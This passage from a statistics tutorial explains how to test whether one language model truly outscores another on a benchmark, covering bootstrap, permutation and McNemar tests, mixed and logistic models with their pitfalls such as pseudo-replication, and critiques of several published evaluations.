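The bootstrap replaces the standard-error formula with simulation. The computer draws 200 questions at random from the benchmark's 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It records A's lead on that set and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded leads form a confidence interval, and their standard deviation estimates the standard error. To get a p-value, Chandrahas subtracts the observed lead from every difference so that they average zero, resamples them, and finds the share of resampled leads that are at least as large as the observed one.

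When the computer draws a question, it has to use that question's scores averaged over all five runs. Redrawing the individual answers too would count the sampling variance nearly twice and raise the standard error in the example to about 2.4 points. If the questions are clustered, the computer draws whole clusters.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages on large benchmarks, where the standard-error formula gives the same result. It is more useful for scores whose standard error has no simple formula, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. With small samples, however, bootstrap intervals are usually too narrow.

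A permutation test compares the observed gap between two models with the gaps that would arise if the labels "A" and "B" were interchangeable. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the steps for a comparison of classifiers on 900 Reddit comments. Each round swaps the two models' answers on each item with 50% probability, then recalculates the gap across all items. After many rounds, the p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. When the gap is a difference in averages, swapping the answers on an item flips the sign of its paired difference, so people also call this a sign-flip test.

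For A and B, the test gives a p-value of about 0.08, the same as the formula. Each coin flip has to apply to a whole question, with all five runs together. Flipping separately for each of the 1,000 pairs of answers would bring back pseudo-replication and give a p-value near 0.02.

The permutation test suits small samples better because it doesn't assume a normal distribution. It is exact if positive and negative differences of the same size are equally likely under the null hypothesis, a slightly stronger assumption than an average gap of zero. With many questions the distinction hardly matters. The test gives only a p-value, so the analyst still needs another method for the confidence interval.

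*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) applies both methods to an engineering benchmark with 150 templates and 15 problems from each. Eleven models answered every problem once. The paper treats the template as the unit of analysis, bootstraps over templates to get confidence intervals, and tests each pair of models by flipping the signs of the 150 template differences. After correction for multiple testing, 36 of the 55 pairs differed significantly, but only three of the ten pairs among the five top-scoring models did.

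### McNemar's test for single runs

If each model has run only once and each answer is scored right or wrong, a paired difference can only be 1, 0 or −1. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models are equally good, each should be right on about half of these.

In the first run of each model, A scored 62.5% and B 59.0%. Suppose that both were right on 97 questions and both wrong on 54, that A alone was right on 28 and that B alone was right on 21. The test asks how often 49 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 28 to 21, and the answer is 39% of the time. A normal approximation is

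z = (28 − 21) / √(28 + 21) = 1.0

which gives a p-value of 0.32. Much of the difference arises because the exact test can take only certain values and so tends to be cautious. A variant called mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed split, and here it also gives 0.32.

A few disagreements can be enough for a significant result if nearly all of them favor the same model. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 tasks, on which a new method fixes eight failures and breaks one success. The other 11 tasks, where the outcome is the same under both methods, don't affect the exact p-value, which is 0.04.

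McNemar's test needs a single right-or-wrong score for each model on each question, so it can't use repeated runs directly. Treating each run's questions as new ones is pseudo-replication, because it counts the same question several times. For the same reason, *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect the limits of their authorization, tests each model separately on its 45 pairs of scenarios, since pooling ten models would count every scenario ten times. Taking a majority vote over the runs gives a single score, but it measures a different quantity. In an example from Wang, a model with a 60% chance of solving each question could reach 100% by voting over enough answers. With five runs, it is better to average each question's results over the runs and use the paired formula or the permutation test.

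Wang shows mathematically that for right-or-wrong scores, the paired formula, the bootstrap and the sign test (also called McNemar's test) give nearly the same result when the gap between the models is small and they disagree on many questions. So on a benchmark of several hundred questions, the choice of test matters much less than the choice of unit of analysis.

### When the benchmark is small

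The normal approximation becomes accurate only as the number of questions grows, and Bowyer and colleagues tested how inaccurate it is with few questions. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in total, and they repeated the whole simulation with five random seeds. Because they knew the true accuracies, they could measure coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true accuracy.

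With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals for a single model's accuracy covered the true value 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. Both these and bootstrap intervals did worse with fewer questions.

One cause is that the estimated variance can be zero. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, its normal interval runs from 100% to 100%. The same happens in a paired comparison when two models agree on every question. The bootstrap fails in the same way because it only resamples the observed results.

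Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternative intervals for a single model's score. The Wilson interval uses the variance implied by each possible true accuracy instead of the variance estimated from the data. The Bayesian interval treats all accuracies as equally likely at first, then updates on the results. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both intervals have a lower limit of 84%.

For two models on the same questions, they propose a Bayesian method that also allows for correlated answers. It draws 10,000 candidate combinations of A's accuracy, B's accuracy and the correlation between their results. It weights each combination by how well it predicts the four counts that McNemar's test starts from, then computes the interval for the accuracy gap from the weighted combinations. In the simulations, these intervals had good coverage at every benchmark size, while coverage from the normal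 and bootstrap methods was far too low on the smallest benchmarks. They also simulated clustered questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage across sizes, and the methods that failed included Miller's clustered formula.

These results are less of a problem for comparing A and B than they seem. The simulated accuracies covered the whole range, including values near 0% and 100%, where the normal interval does worst. In simulations where the two models had equal accuracy, which is the case that determines the false positive rate, the normal and Bayesian paired intervals had very similar coverage. A and B also have mid-range scores on 200 questions. But the paper deliberately sets no threshold above which the normal approximation is safe.

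Later simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) support a simpler replacement. They compared methods on artificial data and on samples from real benchmarks, mostly with 15 to 100 questions. For paired right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test and the Bonett–Price interval. That interval adds one imaginary win for each model before applying the normal formula, so two models that agree on all 30 questions get an interval of about ±9 points instead of zero width. It had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, which performed worse beyond about 125 questions. No bootstrap interval for these scores reached its stated coverage, even with 100 questions.

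According to both studies, the bootstrap and the plain normal interval are poor choices below about 100 questions. The Bonett–Price interval is easier to compute and is supported by more recent evidence, but the Bayesian method also gives the probability that A is better. Both methods assume that each model answers each question once and that the answer is marked right or wrong. Arawjo's software includes versions for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves their validation to later work.

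### Where question averages are enough

The paired formula is sufficient for A and B because both models answered all 200 questions five times. When the data are balanced like this, a mixed model with the matching random effects gives the same standard error. Miller's clustered version also works for grouped questions, provided there are enough groups.

If an agent crashes in three of five runs on some tasks, its averages on those tasks come from only two answers. The formula still gives those tasks the same weight as the others, which wastes information. If crashes are more common on hard tasks or in one model, the averages are also biased.

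The procedure also compares only two models at a time. With four models, two prompts and three judges, an analyst would need a separate test for every pair of combinations, and no test would use information about the questions from the others. The clustered formula, as given here, also can't handle groupings that cut across each other, such as when a task shares a repository with some tasks and a judge with others.

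The most serious gap in this method is that the spread of the paired differences does not reveal run-level variance, meaning shifts that affect scores across a whole run. An analyst who suspects such shifts has to include the run in the analysis.

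## The mixed model term by term

A mixed model is a regression with a separate term for each source of variation, including the run. It uses the individual answers instead of the question averages, so each row of the data table holds one answer. For A and B there are 2,000 rows:

| model | question | run | score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| … | … | … | … |
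| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| … | … | … | … |
| B | 200 | 5 | 0 |

The score of model m on question i in run k is a sum of six terms:

score_mik = μ + α_m + q_i + g_mi + r_mk + e_mik

The overall mean μ is 58.25%, halfway between the two models' scores. The model effect α_m is +1.75 points for A and −1.75 for B, so A leads by 3.5 points. Both μ and α_m are fixed effects, quantities that the analyst estimates for their own sake.

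The other four terms are random. The software treats them as draws from normal distributions centred on zero, and estimates only the variance of each distribution. The question effect q_i is how much easier or harder question i is than average for both models. The model-by-question interaction g_mi is how much better or worse model m does on question i than its overall score and the question's difficulty would predict. If A is unusually good at geometry, its interactions on the geometry questions will be positive. The run effect r_mk shifts all the scores in run k of model m, and the residual e_mik is the random variation left in a single answer.

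The earlier four-part sum had only one deviation for each question, because it described one model at a time. Here that deviation has two parts, q and g, and only the second affects the comparison:

| Random term | Variance in the example | Contribution to the variance of A's lead (squared points) |
|---|---|---|
| Question effect | 0.123 | none, because it cancels |
| Model-by-question interaction | 0.02 | 2 × 0.02 / 200 = 2.0 |
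| Run effect | 0 | 2 × 0 / 5 = 0 |
| Residual | 0.10 | 2 × 0.10 / 1,000 = 2.0 |

The factor of 2 appears because both models contribute. For the same reason, the variance of the gap across questions, w = 0.04, is twice the interaction variance.

The usual software is lme4, a package for the statistical language R. Its formula for this mixed model is

`score ~ model + (1|question) + (1|model:question) + (1|model:run)`

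The software adds μ and the residual automatically. The plain word `model` is the fixed effect. A term such as `(1|question)` gives every question its own random deviation, and a colon gives one to every combination, so there are 400 interactions and ten run effects. (Scores of 0 and 1 are not normally distributed, so many analysts prefer a logistic version, which has the same terms on a different scale.)

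The software also predicts the individual deviations, and it pulls each one towards zero (called shrinkage) because part of any observed deviation is luck. On question 1, A was right four times out of five and B twice, a gap of 40 points when the average gap is 3.5. In the example, half of the variance of the paired differences comes from sampling, so the mixed model halves the 36.5-point excess over the average and predicts a true gap of about 22 points. With more runs, it would shrink the gap less.

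### When it gives the same answer as the paired test

A and B each have five answers to every question. If the analyst leaves out the run term, the mixed model estimates a lead of 3.5 points with a standard error of

√[(2 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.10/5) / 200] = 0.020

This gives the same result and p-value as the paired test, because the numerator is the variance of the paired differences. A mixed model therefore adds nothing to a balanced comparison of two language models unless run effects are a concern.

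Adding the run term changes the result slightly, though the change could easily be noise. The ten run scores vary a little more than they would if the answers were independent, and the software would estimate a run-level standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The standard error then rises to 2.1 points and the p-value to 0.09.

The mixed model is more useful when answers are missing. If A crashed in three of its five runs on a question, the variance of the difference on that question rises from 0.08 to 0.11, and the mixed model gives the question about three quarters of the weight of a complete one. The model cannot correct for crashes that happen mainly in attempts that would have failed anyway.

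### Leaving out the interaction

With several runs per model, shortening the formula to `score ~ model + (1|question)` is the most serious error an analyst can make with these data. Many analysts do this, and the shorter formula seems adequate because it has a term for questions.

Without its own term, the interaction becomes part of the residual. The software then treats it as independent noise in each of a model's 1,000 answers, although it takes only 200 independent values per model. The residual variance rises only from 0.10 to 0.111, and the standard error falls from 2.0 points to √(2 × 0.111 / 1,000), or 1.5 points. The two-tailed p-value falls from 0.080 to 0.019, so A's lead appears significant. This is pseudo-replication again, but it is harder to notice because the analysis looks sophisticated.

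As with pooled answers, the error grows with the number of runs:

| Runs per model | Correct standard error | Standard error without the interaction | False positives at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | 5% |
| 5 | 2.0 points | 1.5 points | 14% |
| 50 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points | 54% |

The short formula is correct when there is only one run. Each model then has a single answer to each question, so the data can't separate a model's particular weakness on that question from bad luck. The residual contains both, and both take 200 independent values per model. If the analyst tries to add the interaction, lme4 stops with an error message. The formula becomes wrong when someone who learned it on single-run data adds more runs and keeps using it.

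*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with an invented 28-day trial of two cat-food recipes on only seven cats. Running the trial for longer would not show what other cats prefer. In a benchmark, the questions are like the cats, the models like the recipes and the runs like the days.

Their general rule is that when the data contain several observations of the same unit under the same treatment, the mixed model needs a random deviation in the treatment's effect for each unit. Psycholinguists call this deviation a random slope, and a deviation that shifts all of a unit's scores a random intercept. The lme4 term `(1|model:question)` is written like a random intercept, but it lets the difference between models vary by question, as a random slope would.

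A reader can often detect the omission from the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information behind a variance estimate. The correct figure for A and B is 199, but the short formula gives 1,799, which 200 questions cannot justify. Barr and colleagues describe the same warning sign in experiments with people.

A tutorial for vitals, a tidyverse R package for evaluating language models, uses the short formula. It runs three models three times each on 25 questions and fits `score ~ LLM + (1|id)`, where `id` is the question. The p-value for any difference between the models is 0.861 with one run and 0.273 with all three. The tutorial attributes the drop to the larger number of data points. The estimates also changed, so it is unclear from these p-values how much of the drop comes from omitting the interaction. The tutorial also warns that ignoring correlation between answers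 reduces power. This is true when the analysis ignores that the models answered the same questions, but not when it treats repeated runs as independent data (pseudo-replication).

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap. It compared the judgements of moral dilemmas made by language models working alone and in groups, with each trial run three times. Its best-fitting statistical model allows for differences between dilemmas and for a trend over repetitions, but it doesn't let the effect of working in a group differ between dilemmas. The standard error of the overall effect is therefore probably too small, though the effect was 6.8 standard errors and might well remain significant after correction.

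### Runs belong to one model

Run 1 of A and run 1 of B are unrelated despite having the same number, so runs are nested within models. The term `(1|model:run)` expresses this nesting by giving each of the ten runs its own effect. Questions are crossed with models because both models answer the same ones.

Writing `(1|run)` instead would create only five random effects, each shared by one run of A and one run of B. A shared shift cancels when we subtract one score from the other, so the term would not change the standard error of the gap. The analysis would leave out run-level variance, as the paired formula does. Giving the runs unique labels, A1 to A5 and B1 to B5, also solves the problem, because `(1|run)` then creates ten effects.

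If the analyst ran both models side by side on five evenings, a term for the evening can account for the effect of server load on both models' scores. The formula still needs `(1|model:run)` for shifts that affected only one model.

Run effects matter most when each run is a separately trained model. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 72 small language models, using three random seeds for each of 24 training conditions, to find out whether grammar learned in one language carries over to English. The models judged which of two sentences was grammatical, on one test with 50,400 sentence pairs and another with 130. The analysis used a Bayesian logistic mixed model with the random effects `(1|run) + (1|item)`, where an item is a sentence pair. Each combination of condition and seed counts as a different run, so runs are correctly nested within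 conditions.

The run term greatly affects their conclusions. In one comparison on the larger test, models trained first on German scored 1.68 points higher in English if the German text had included sentences that reveal the grammatical rule. Treating all the answers as independent would give a margin of roughly ±0.4 points, which would make the gain look certain. But the mixed model's 95% interval, on the log-odds scale of logistic regression, runs from 0.017 to 0.221 and only just excludes zero. The tens of thousands of sentence pairs cannot make up for having only six trained models that contribute directly to this comparison.

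Yamaguchi and colleagues did not include an item-by-condition term, although they tested every item in three runs per condition. On the test with 130 items, this could make the intervals noticeably too narrow. The larger test has 50,400 sentences, so w/n is tiny and the omission would hardly matter if the sentences were independent. They are far from independent, though, because they come from only four grammatical constructions.

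### Whether questions should be fixed or random

A test of generalized accuracy treats the questions as random, and a test of benchmark accuracy treats them as fixed. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark warned against confusing the two, a mistake he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) retells his example, in which two researchers tested the same hypothesis on different samples of 20 words. Both found significant results, but these contradicted each other because each researcher had treated 20 words as if they were the whole language.

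In a balanced comparison, replacing `(1|question)` with a fixed effect for every question leaves the standard error of A's lead at 2.0 points, because question difficulty cancels either way. The standard error changes only if the interactions become fixed as well. The residual is then the only source of chance, so the standard error falls to √(0.20/1,000), or 1.4 points, and the p-value is 0.013. This is a valid test of benchmark accuracy, but it requires 400 coefficients. The analyst also has to average the gap over all 200 questions, because the software's default coefficient for the model is the gap on one reference question. Comparing the run averages gives nearly the same result with much less work.

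The short formula without the interaction gave 1.5 points, close to this figure. An analyst who uses it gets roughly the right answer for benchmark accuracy but will probably present that answer as evidence about the wider population.

Treating questions as fixed makes sense when nobody wants to generalize beyond them, as with the published driving test in Wang's example. Prompts and judges can also be treated as fixed or random, and the practical argument for fixed effects is stronger for them because two prompts or three judges are too few to estimate a variance well. It is usually better to treat them as fixed and claim nothing about other prompts or judges.

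### Six models on MMLU-Pro

With more than two language models, one mixed model can estimate all the gaps between them together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) applies this approach to six open models with about seven billion parameters each. All six answered the same 1,497 questions in 14 subject categories of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Each model answered each question once, so the formula can omit the model-by-question interaction.

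The choice of random effects changed the precision considerably:

| Method | Residual variance | Standard error of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed model with a category term only | 0.1834 | 1.57 points |
| Mixed model with category and question terms | 0.1265 | 1.30 points |
| Paired test, for the best and worst models | not applicable | 1.28 points |

The first row is Mandujano Reyes's first attempt, which had a term for category but not for question. A category term captures the difference between law and physics questions, but most differences in difficulty are between questions in the same category. These stayed in the residual, so the standard error was close to the unpaired figure of 1.6 points. Adding the question term restored the pairing. Mandujano Reyes recommends comparing a mixed model's standard error with the unpaired one as a check. If they are close, the model probably lacks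 the term that pairs the answers. This mistake is less dangerous than omitting the interaction from repeated runs, because it makes the standard error too large instead of too small.

The mixed model gives every pair of models the same standard error of 1.30 points, while the paired tests give between 1.13 and 1.40. The smallest is for Yi-6B and its chat version, which tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The mixed model averages over such differences because it estimates only one residual variance. On a leaderboard with several versions of the same model, separate paired tests will therefore be more accurate than this formula for the closely related pairs. With repeated runs, the lme4 term `(0 + model|question)` allows a different correlation for each pair, but for six models it requires estimating 21 variances and covariances.

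**Clusters.** Mandujano Reyes also states that the mixed model with cluster and question terms recovers Miller's clustered standard error for the gap between two models. This appears to be wrong. The cluster effect in the equation is the same for every model, so a difficult passage lowers A's and B's scores equally and the effect cancels in the subtraction. As a result, the mixed model sets the correlation between paired differences within a cluster to zero, while Miller's formula estimates that correlation from the data.

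The paper's derivation is for the average score of a single model, where the cluster effect doesn't cancel and the claim holds under the paper's assumptions. The paper's results show that the claim fails for gaps between models. The F statistic, which tests for any difference among the six models, is 4.45 with the question term alone and stays at 4.45 when the category term is added.

To widen the standard error of a gap, the formula needs a model-by-cluster term, which allows one model to be better than another at a particular passage. In the earlier example with 40 passages, a mixed model with only a shared passage effect reports a standard error of 2.0 points. Adding `(1|model:passage)` raises it to 2.8, in agreement with the clustered formula. So the paper's advice to fit cluster and question terms instead of calculating a clustered standard error is safe for a single score but not for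 a comparison. (The 14 MMLU-Pro subjects are arguably not a sample of subjects at all, and a claim limited to those 14 would not need the extra term.)

### How many random effects to include

Every new factor in an evaluation, such as a prompt or a judge, adds possible interactions, and the formula can soon become too complex for the data. Psycholinguists have argued for more than a decade about how many terms to include. Their experiments have the same structure as a benchmark, with many people responding to the same words or sentences under different conditions.

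Barr and colleagues recommend including every random effect that the design allows, which they call the maximal structure. They argue that studies planned to detect treatment effects often have too little data to detect a random slope, so an analyst who drops every slope that is not significant will drop some that are real. They also point out that there are no agreed criteria for dropping terms, so researchers can choose whichever criteria suit them. In their simulations, statistical models with only random intercepts could have very high false positive rates, while maximal models lost little power even when the slopes were unnecessary.

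Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) replied in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* that the data are often insufficient to estimate maximal structures. They reanalysed an experiment with 56 people, 32 items and three two-level factors, for which the maximal structure has 72 random-effect variances and correlations. The software found a solution after 39,004 iterations, but a check showed that many of the estimated dimensions had no variation. Bates and colleagues removed correlations and variances step by step, as long as the fit did not become significantly worse, and ended with three variances and one correlation. The conclusions about the treatments stayed the same in this experiment and the others they reanalysed.

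Largely the same group simulated how much power the maximal structure can lose. In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 data sets with 50 people, 20 items and two conditions. When the effect of the condition did not vary between people or items, the maximal structure detected it 36.4% of the time and the intercepts-only version 45.5%. The maximal structure's false positive rate was 3.0%, below the intended 5%. Matuschek and colleagues then used a test of fit to choose the structure, with a lenient threshold of 0.2 for keeping a term. This gave more power than the maximal structure when the slopes varied little, and its false positive rate was never much higher than the maximal structure's highest rate.

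Both sides agree that leaving out a random slope that matters leads to false positives. Bates and colleagues consider it essential to test a treatment with its random slope in the model, but they object to adding dozens of parameters that the data cannot support.

For A and B the interaction is a single variance, which 200 questions are enough to estimate. If the gap did not vary between questions, keeping the term would make the standard error about 2% too large on average. Leaving it out when the variance is 0.02 makes the standard error 25% too small. Testing whether the term is needed would gain little, and the test would be unreliable in a small evaluation. With 25 questions, three runs and the same variances, a test at the 0.05 level would miss the interaction more than half the time. Barr and colleagues therefore have the better argument for this term.

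Whether to include the run term is harder to decide, because ten runs give little information about run-level variance. The mixed model should include it if the runs took place on different evenings or used separately trained copies of a language model, since both are reasons to expect scores to shift between runs. Including it can cause problems with degrees of freedom and variance estimates of exactly zero.

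### A small study with three models

Benito-Santos and colleagues followed the advice of Bates and colleagues to keep the random effects simple. They fine-tuned language models to detect and classify sexism in English and Spanish tweets, and asked whether the models did better in English. Three of the models were multilingual. Each did three tasks in both languages, and each task was scored in two ways, which makes 36 scores in total. The outcome was the share of the possible improvement over a simple baseline that a model achieved.

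The mixed model had one random effect, an intercept for each of the three multilingual models. It estimated English's advantage at 0.032 (standard error 0.011, 22 degrees of freedom, p = 0.011). A repeated-measures ANOVA, an older method that compares the average language effect with its variation between models, gave a p-value of 0.045.

Under the rule of Barr and colleagues, the mixed model should also have let the language effect differ between models, because each model has six scores in each language. Its 22 degrees of freedom, far too many for three models, are a sign of this omission. The omission did not make the standard error too small here. The ANOVA result implies a standard error of about 0.007, lower than the mixed model's, because the advantage for English was very similar in all three models. But with only three models that similarity could be luck, and the ANOVA allows for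 this by using 2 degrees of freedom. Its p-value of 0.045 is the better guide for a claim about multilingual models in general, though three models provide very little evidence for any such claim.

The same paper gets the structure right for six models that each worked in only one language, so there is no language slope to estimate. The random effects are `(1|architecture/model)`, which nests the English and Spanish versions within their shared architecture. The estimated difference is 0.004, with a standard error of 0.020 and 4 degrees of freedom, so there is no sign of a difference.

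Benito-Santos and colleagues also deleted scores at random to compare the methods on incomplete data. With the mixed model, the language effect remained significant in 95% of trials when 10% of the scores were missing, and in 53% when 20% were missing. The ANOVA gave no sensible estimates even with 5% missing, because it discards every language model that lacks a score.

Finally, they fitted two simpler statistical models to the complete multilingual data, leaving out interactions between language, task and scoring method. The estimated advantage for English was still 0.032, but the standard error doubled to 0.022 and the p-value rose to about 0.16. Matuschek and colleagues note that with balanced data, changing the random effects also affects only the standard error, not the estimate. An analyst can therefore change whether the result is significant without changing the reported gap, and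 readers can check this only if the paper gives the full model formula.

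## Right-or-wrong scores: logistic and Bayesian mixed models

The mixed model above treats each score as a sum of effects plus normally distributed noise, but each of the 2,000 answers scores either 0 or 1. This mismatch matters little for A and B, because they answer 200 questions and score near the middle of the scale. Mandujano Reyes recommends treating the linear tests as approximate for right-or-wrong data and checking them against another method. For the six models on MMLU-Pro, a rank-based test gave the same p-value as the linear test, 0.00048. But those models all scored between 24% and 29%, and the linear approximation gets worse as scores approach 0% or 100%.

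Treating right-or-wrong scores as normally distributed can give impossible values. If a language model solves 49 of 50 questions, its normal 95% interval runs from 94.1% to 101.9%. A linear mixed model also assumes the same residual variance everywhere, but the variance of a single answer is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the expected score. That is 0.25 at an expected score of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. If an analysis includes one language model at each level, it will use a residual variance that is too small for the first and far too large for the second.

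Another problem is that the linear formula gives A the same 3.5-point advantage on every question before interactions, but A can't be ahead on a question that B always solves. The software has to treat the missing points as an interaction, so some of the model-by-question interaction measured in percentage points arises only because scores can't exceed 100%.

### From log-odds to percentage points

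A logistic mixed model applies the sum of effects to the log-odds of a correct answer instead of the score. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds, or logit, are their natural logarithm:

logit(*p*) = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Log-odds can take any value, so no combination of effects can push a probability below 0% or above 100%. With the same terms as before, the formula is

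logit(p_mik) = μ + α_m + q_i + g_mi + r_mk

The residual has gone, because the probability itself determines how much a single answer varies. In lme4 the analyst writes

`glmer(score ~ model + (1|question) + (1|model:question) + (1|model:run), family = binomial)`

A's average of 60% corresponds to odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 and log-odds of 0.405. B's 56.5% corresponds to odds of 1.299 and log-odds of 0.261. The difference in log-odds is 0.144, and raising e to that power gives the odds ratio, 1.155. Converting the odds ratio back to percentage points requires a baseline, which here is B's odds. Multiplying them by 1.155 gives 1.5, and 1.5/(1 + 1.5) is 60%.

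The gap that an odds ratio represents depends on the baseline. If B scored 95%, an odds ratio of 1.155 would put A only 0.6 points ahead. *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits* gives an example where an odds ratio of 2.67 corresponds to a gap between 20% and 40% in one group and between 90% and 96% in another. Readers who see only an odds ratio therefore can't tell whether the difference matters to them.

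It also helps to check what the odds are odds of. McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, had eight language models answer yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers and compared them with a logistic mixed model. Its outcome was whether a model answered yes, not whether it was right. Two models could have an odds ratio of exactly 1 and still say yes to different papers. (A separate comparison found more than 90% agreement between the five strongest models, which is better evidence that they were interchangeable.)

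### The typical question and the average score

The logistic mixed model would give about 1.41 for A and B, not 1.155, because it compares them on the same question, and questions differ greatly in difficulty.

The variance components in the example correspond to question effects with a standard deviation of about 3.4 in log-odds, if they are normally distributed. On a typical question, where all the random effects are zero, A has log-odds of 0.97 and B 0.63. Those are probabilities of 72.5% and 65.2%, a gap of 7.3 points. But many questions are far from typical, and the same advantage in log-odds is worth little on a question that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail:

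| B's chance on the question | A's chance at an odds ratio of 1.41 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 13.5% | 3.5 points |
| 50% | 58.5% | 8.5 points |
| 90% | 92.7% | 2.7 points |
| 99% | 99.3% | 0.3 points |

Averaged over all the questions, the gap is 3.5 points again. Statisticians call 1.41 the conditional odds ratio and 1.155 the marginal one. According to *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome*, which covers medical trials that group patients by hospital, marginal odds ratios tend to be closer to 1, the discrepancy grows with the intraclass correlation, and the two agree when the treatment has no effect. The choice of odds ratio therefore changes how large A's lead looks but has little effect on the test of whether A leads.

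The example has an unusually wide spread of difficulty. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in multimodal models, the standard deviation between items was about 1.7 in log-odds. With that spread, a 3.5-point lead would correspond to a conditional odds ratio of about 1.24. Even so, the conditional effect can differ noticeably from the average change in accuracy. In the grammar experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, the overall effect of helpful sentences in the first language was 0.121 in log-odds. That is a gain of 3 points on a sentence pair that models get right half the time, but the average gain in accuracy over the same twelve conditions was only 1.7 points.

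To recover the gap in average accuracy, the analyst computes marginal means. The analyst adds up A's terms for each of the 200 questions, converts each sum to a probability, and averages the 200 probabilities, then does the same for B and subtracts. The conversion has to come before the averaging, because converting the average log-odds gives a different number. *Creation of Interpretable Summary Measures in Displaying Results from Mixed-effects Logit Models* warns for the same reason that exponentiating a coefficient is not enough. Averaging over the 200 questions gives benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, the analyst draws a large number of new questions from the fitted distributions and averages over those.

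The usual R package for marginal means, emmeans, sets the random effects to zero by default. For A and B it would therefore report 72.5% and 65.2%, which are the chances of a correct answer on a typical question, not expected benchmark scores. With complete data, the correct marginal means are almost the same as the raw averages, so a simple comparison of A and B gains little from a logistic model. The logistic model becomes useful when scores are close to 0% or 100%, or when answers are missing.

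### Eight models on 105 mathematics problems

Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, used a logistic mixed model to study repeated runs. They gave eight models the 105 problems of AI4Math, in English and in Spanish, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Each model attempted every problem three times in each of these four conditions, at temperature 0.7, which makes 10,080 answers in total. They chose the formula

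`correct ~ model + language + (1|problem_id) + (1|problem_id:run)`

Grok-4 had the highest score, 79.7%, and o3-mini came second with 77.5%. The odds ratio for o3-mini relative to Grok-4 was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.17, which includes 1, so the study could not show that either model was better. The odds ratio calculated from the raw scores is 0.88, which is closer to 1, as expected for a marginal odds ratio.

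Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues included the term `(1|problem_id:run)` to capture variation between runs, but they did not nest the runs within models. All eight models' first attempts at a problem therefore share one effect, which cancels out of any comparison between models.

The formula also has no model-by-problem term, although this interaction is clearly present in the data. For example, o3-mini did better than Grok-4 on eight problems that involved spatial visualization. The interval for o3-mini is therefore probably too narrow, but the conclusion would not change because a wider interval would still include 1.

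A comparison by Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the gaps between models vary in ways the formula doesn't allow for, though they interpreted it the other way. They tested whether the gaps differ across the seven areas of mathematics, using BIC, a measure of fit that penalizes every extra parameter. The version without such differences had the better BIC by 163 points, and they concluded that the order of the models is stable across areas. But the penalty for the 42 extra parameters is about 387 points, so the differences must have improved the fit by about 224 points, when chance alone would give about 42. Either the models have different strengths in different areas, or their relative strengths vary from problem to problem within an area.

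**Rank inversions.** The study's best-known result is that in 10 of 12 "slices", a single run ranked at least one pair of models in a different order than all three runs combined. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues define a slice as a combination of language and prompt, but there are only four such combinations, so the 12 slices are presumably those four in each of three runs. Eight models form 28 pairs, and a slice counts even if only two nearly equal models swap places, so a high figure is likely.

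The "ground truth" is the ranking from all three runs, which include the single run being compared with it. The two rankings therefore agree more than they would if the ground truth came from separate runs. Averaging three runs is also guaranteed to remove the inversions, because the three-run ranking is then compared with itself. The result shows that single-run rankings are unstable, but it can't show that three runs, or the two recommended as a default, are enough.

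**Standard errors.** The reported standard error of a model's accuracy falls from 0.0288 with one run to 0.0285 with two and 0.0273 with three. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues say it falls roughly as 1/√R, where R is the number of runs. At that rate, three runs would reduce it by 42%, to 0.0166, but the actual reduction is 5%.

The three reported standard errors look like estimates of the standard deviation of single-run scores, which stays the same however many runs there are. The average correlation between runs, 0.68, implies that this standard deviation is about 0.027. Uncertainty from the choice of problems, which extra runs can't reduce, would explain a small reduction, but the reported values are much too small to include it. With 105 problems and a score of 60%, a standard error that included it would be about 0.048 for a single run. If the figures do measure single-run spread, they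 don't support the study's conclusion that repetition hardly narrows confidence intervals. For the gap between A and B, going from one run to three cuts the standard error from 3.5 points to 2.3.

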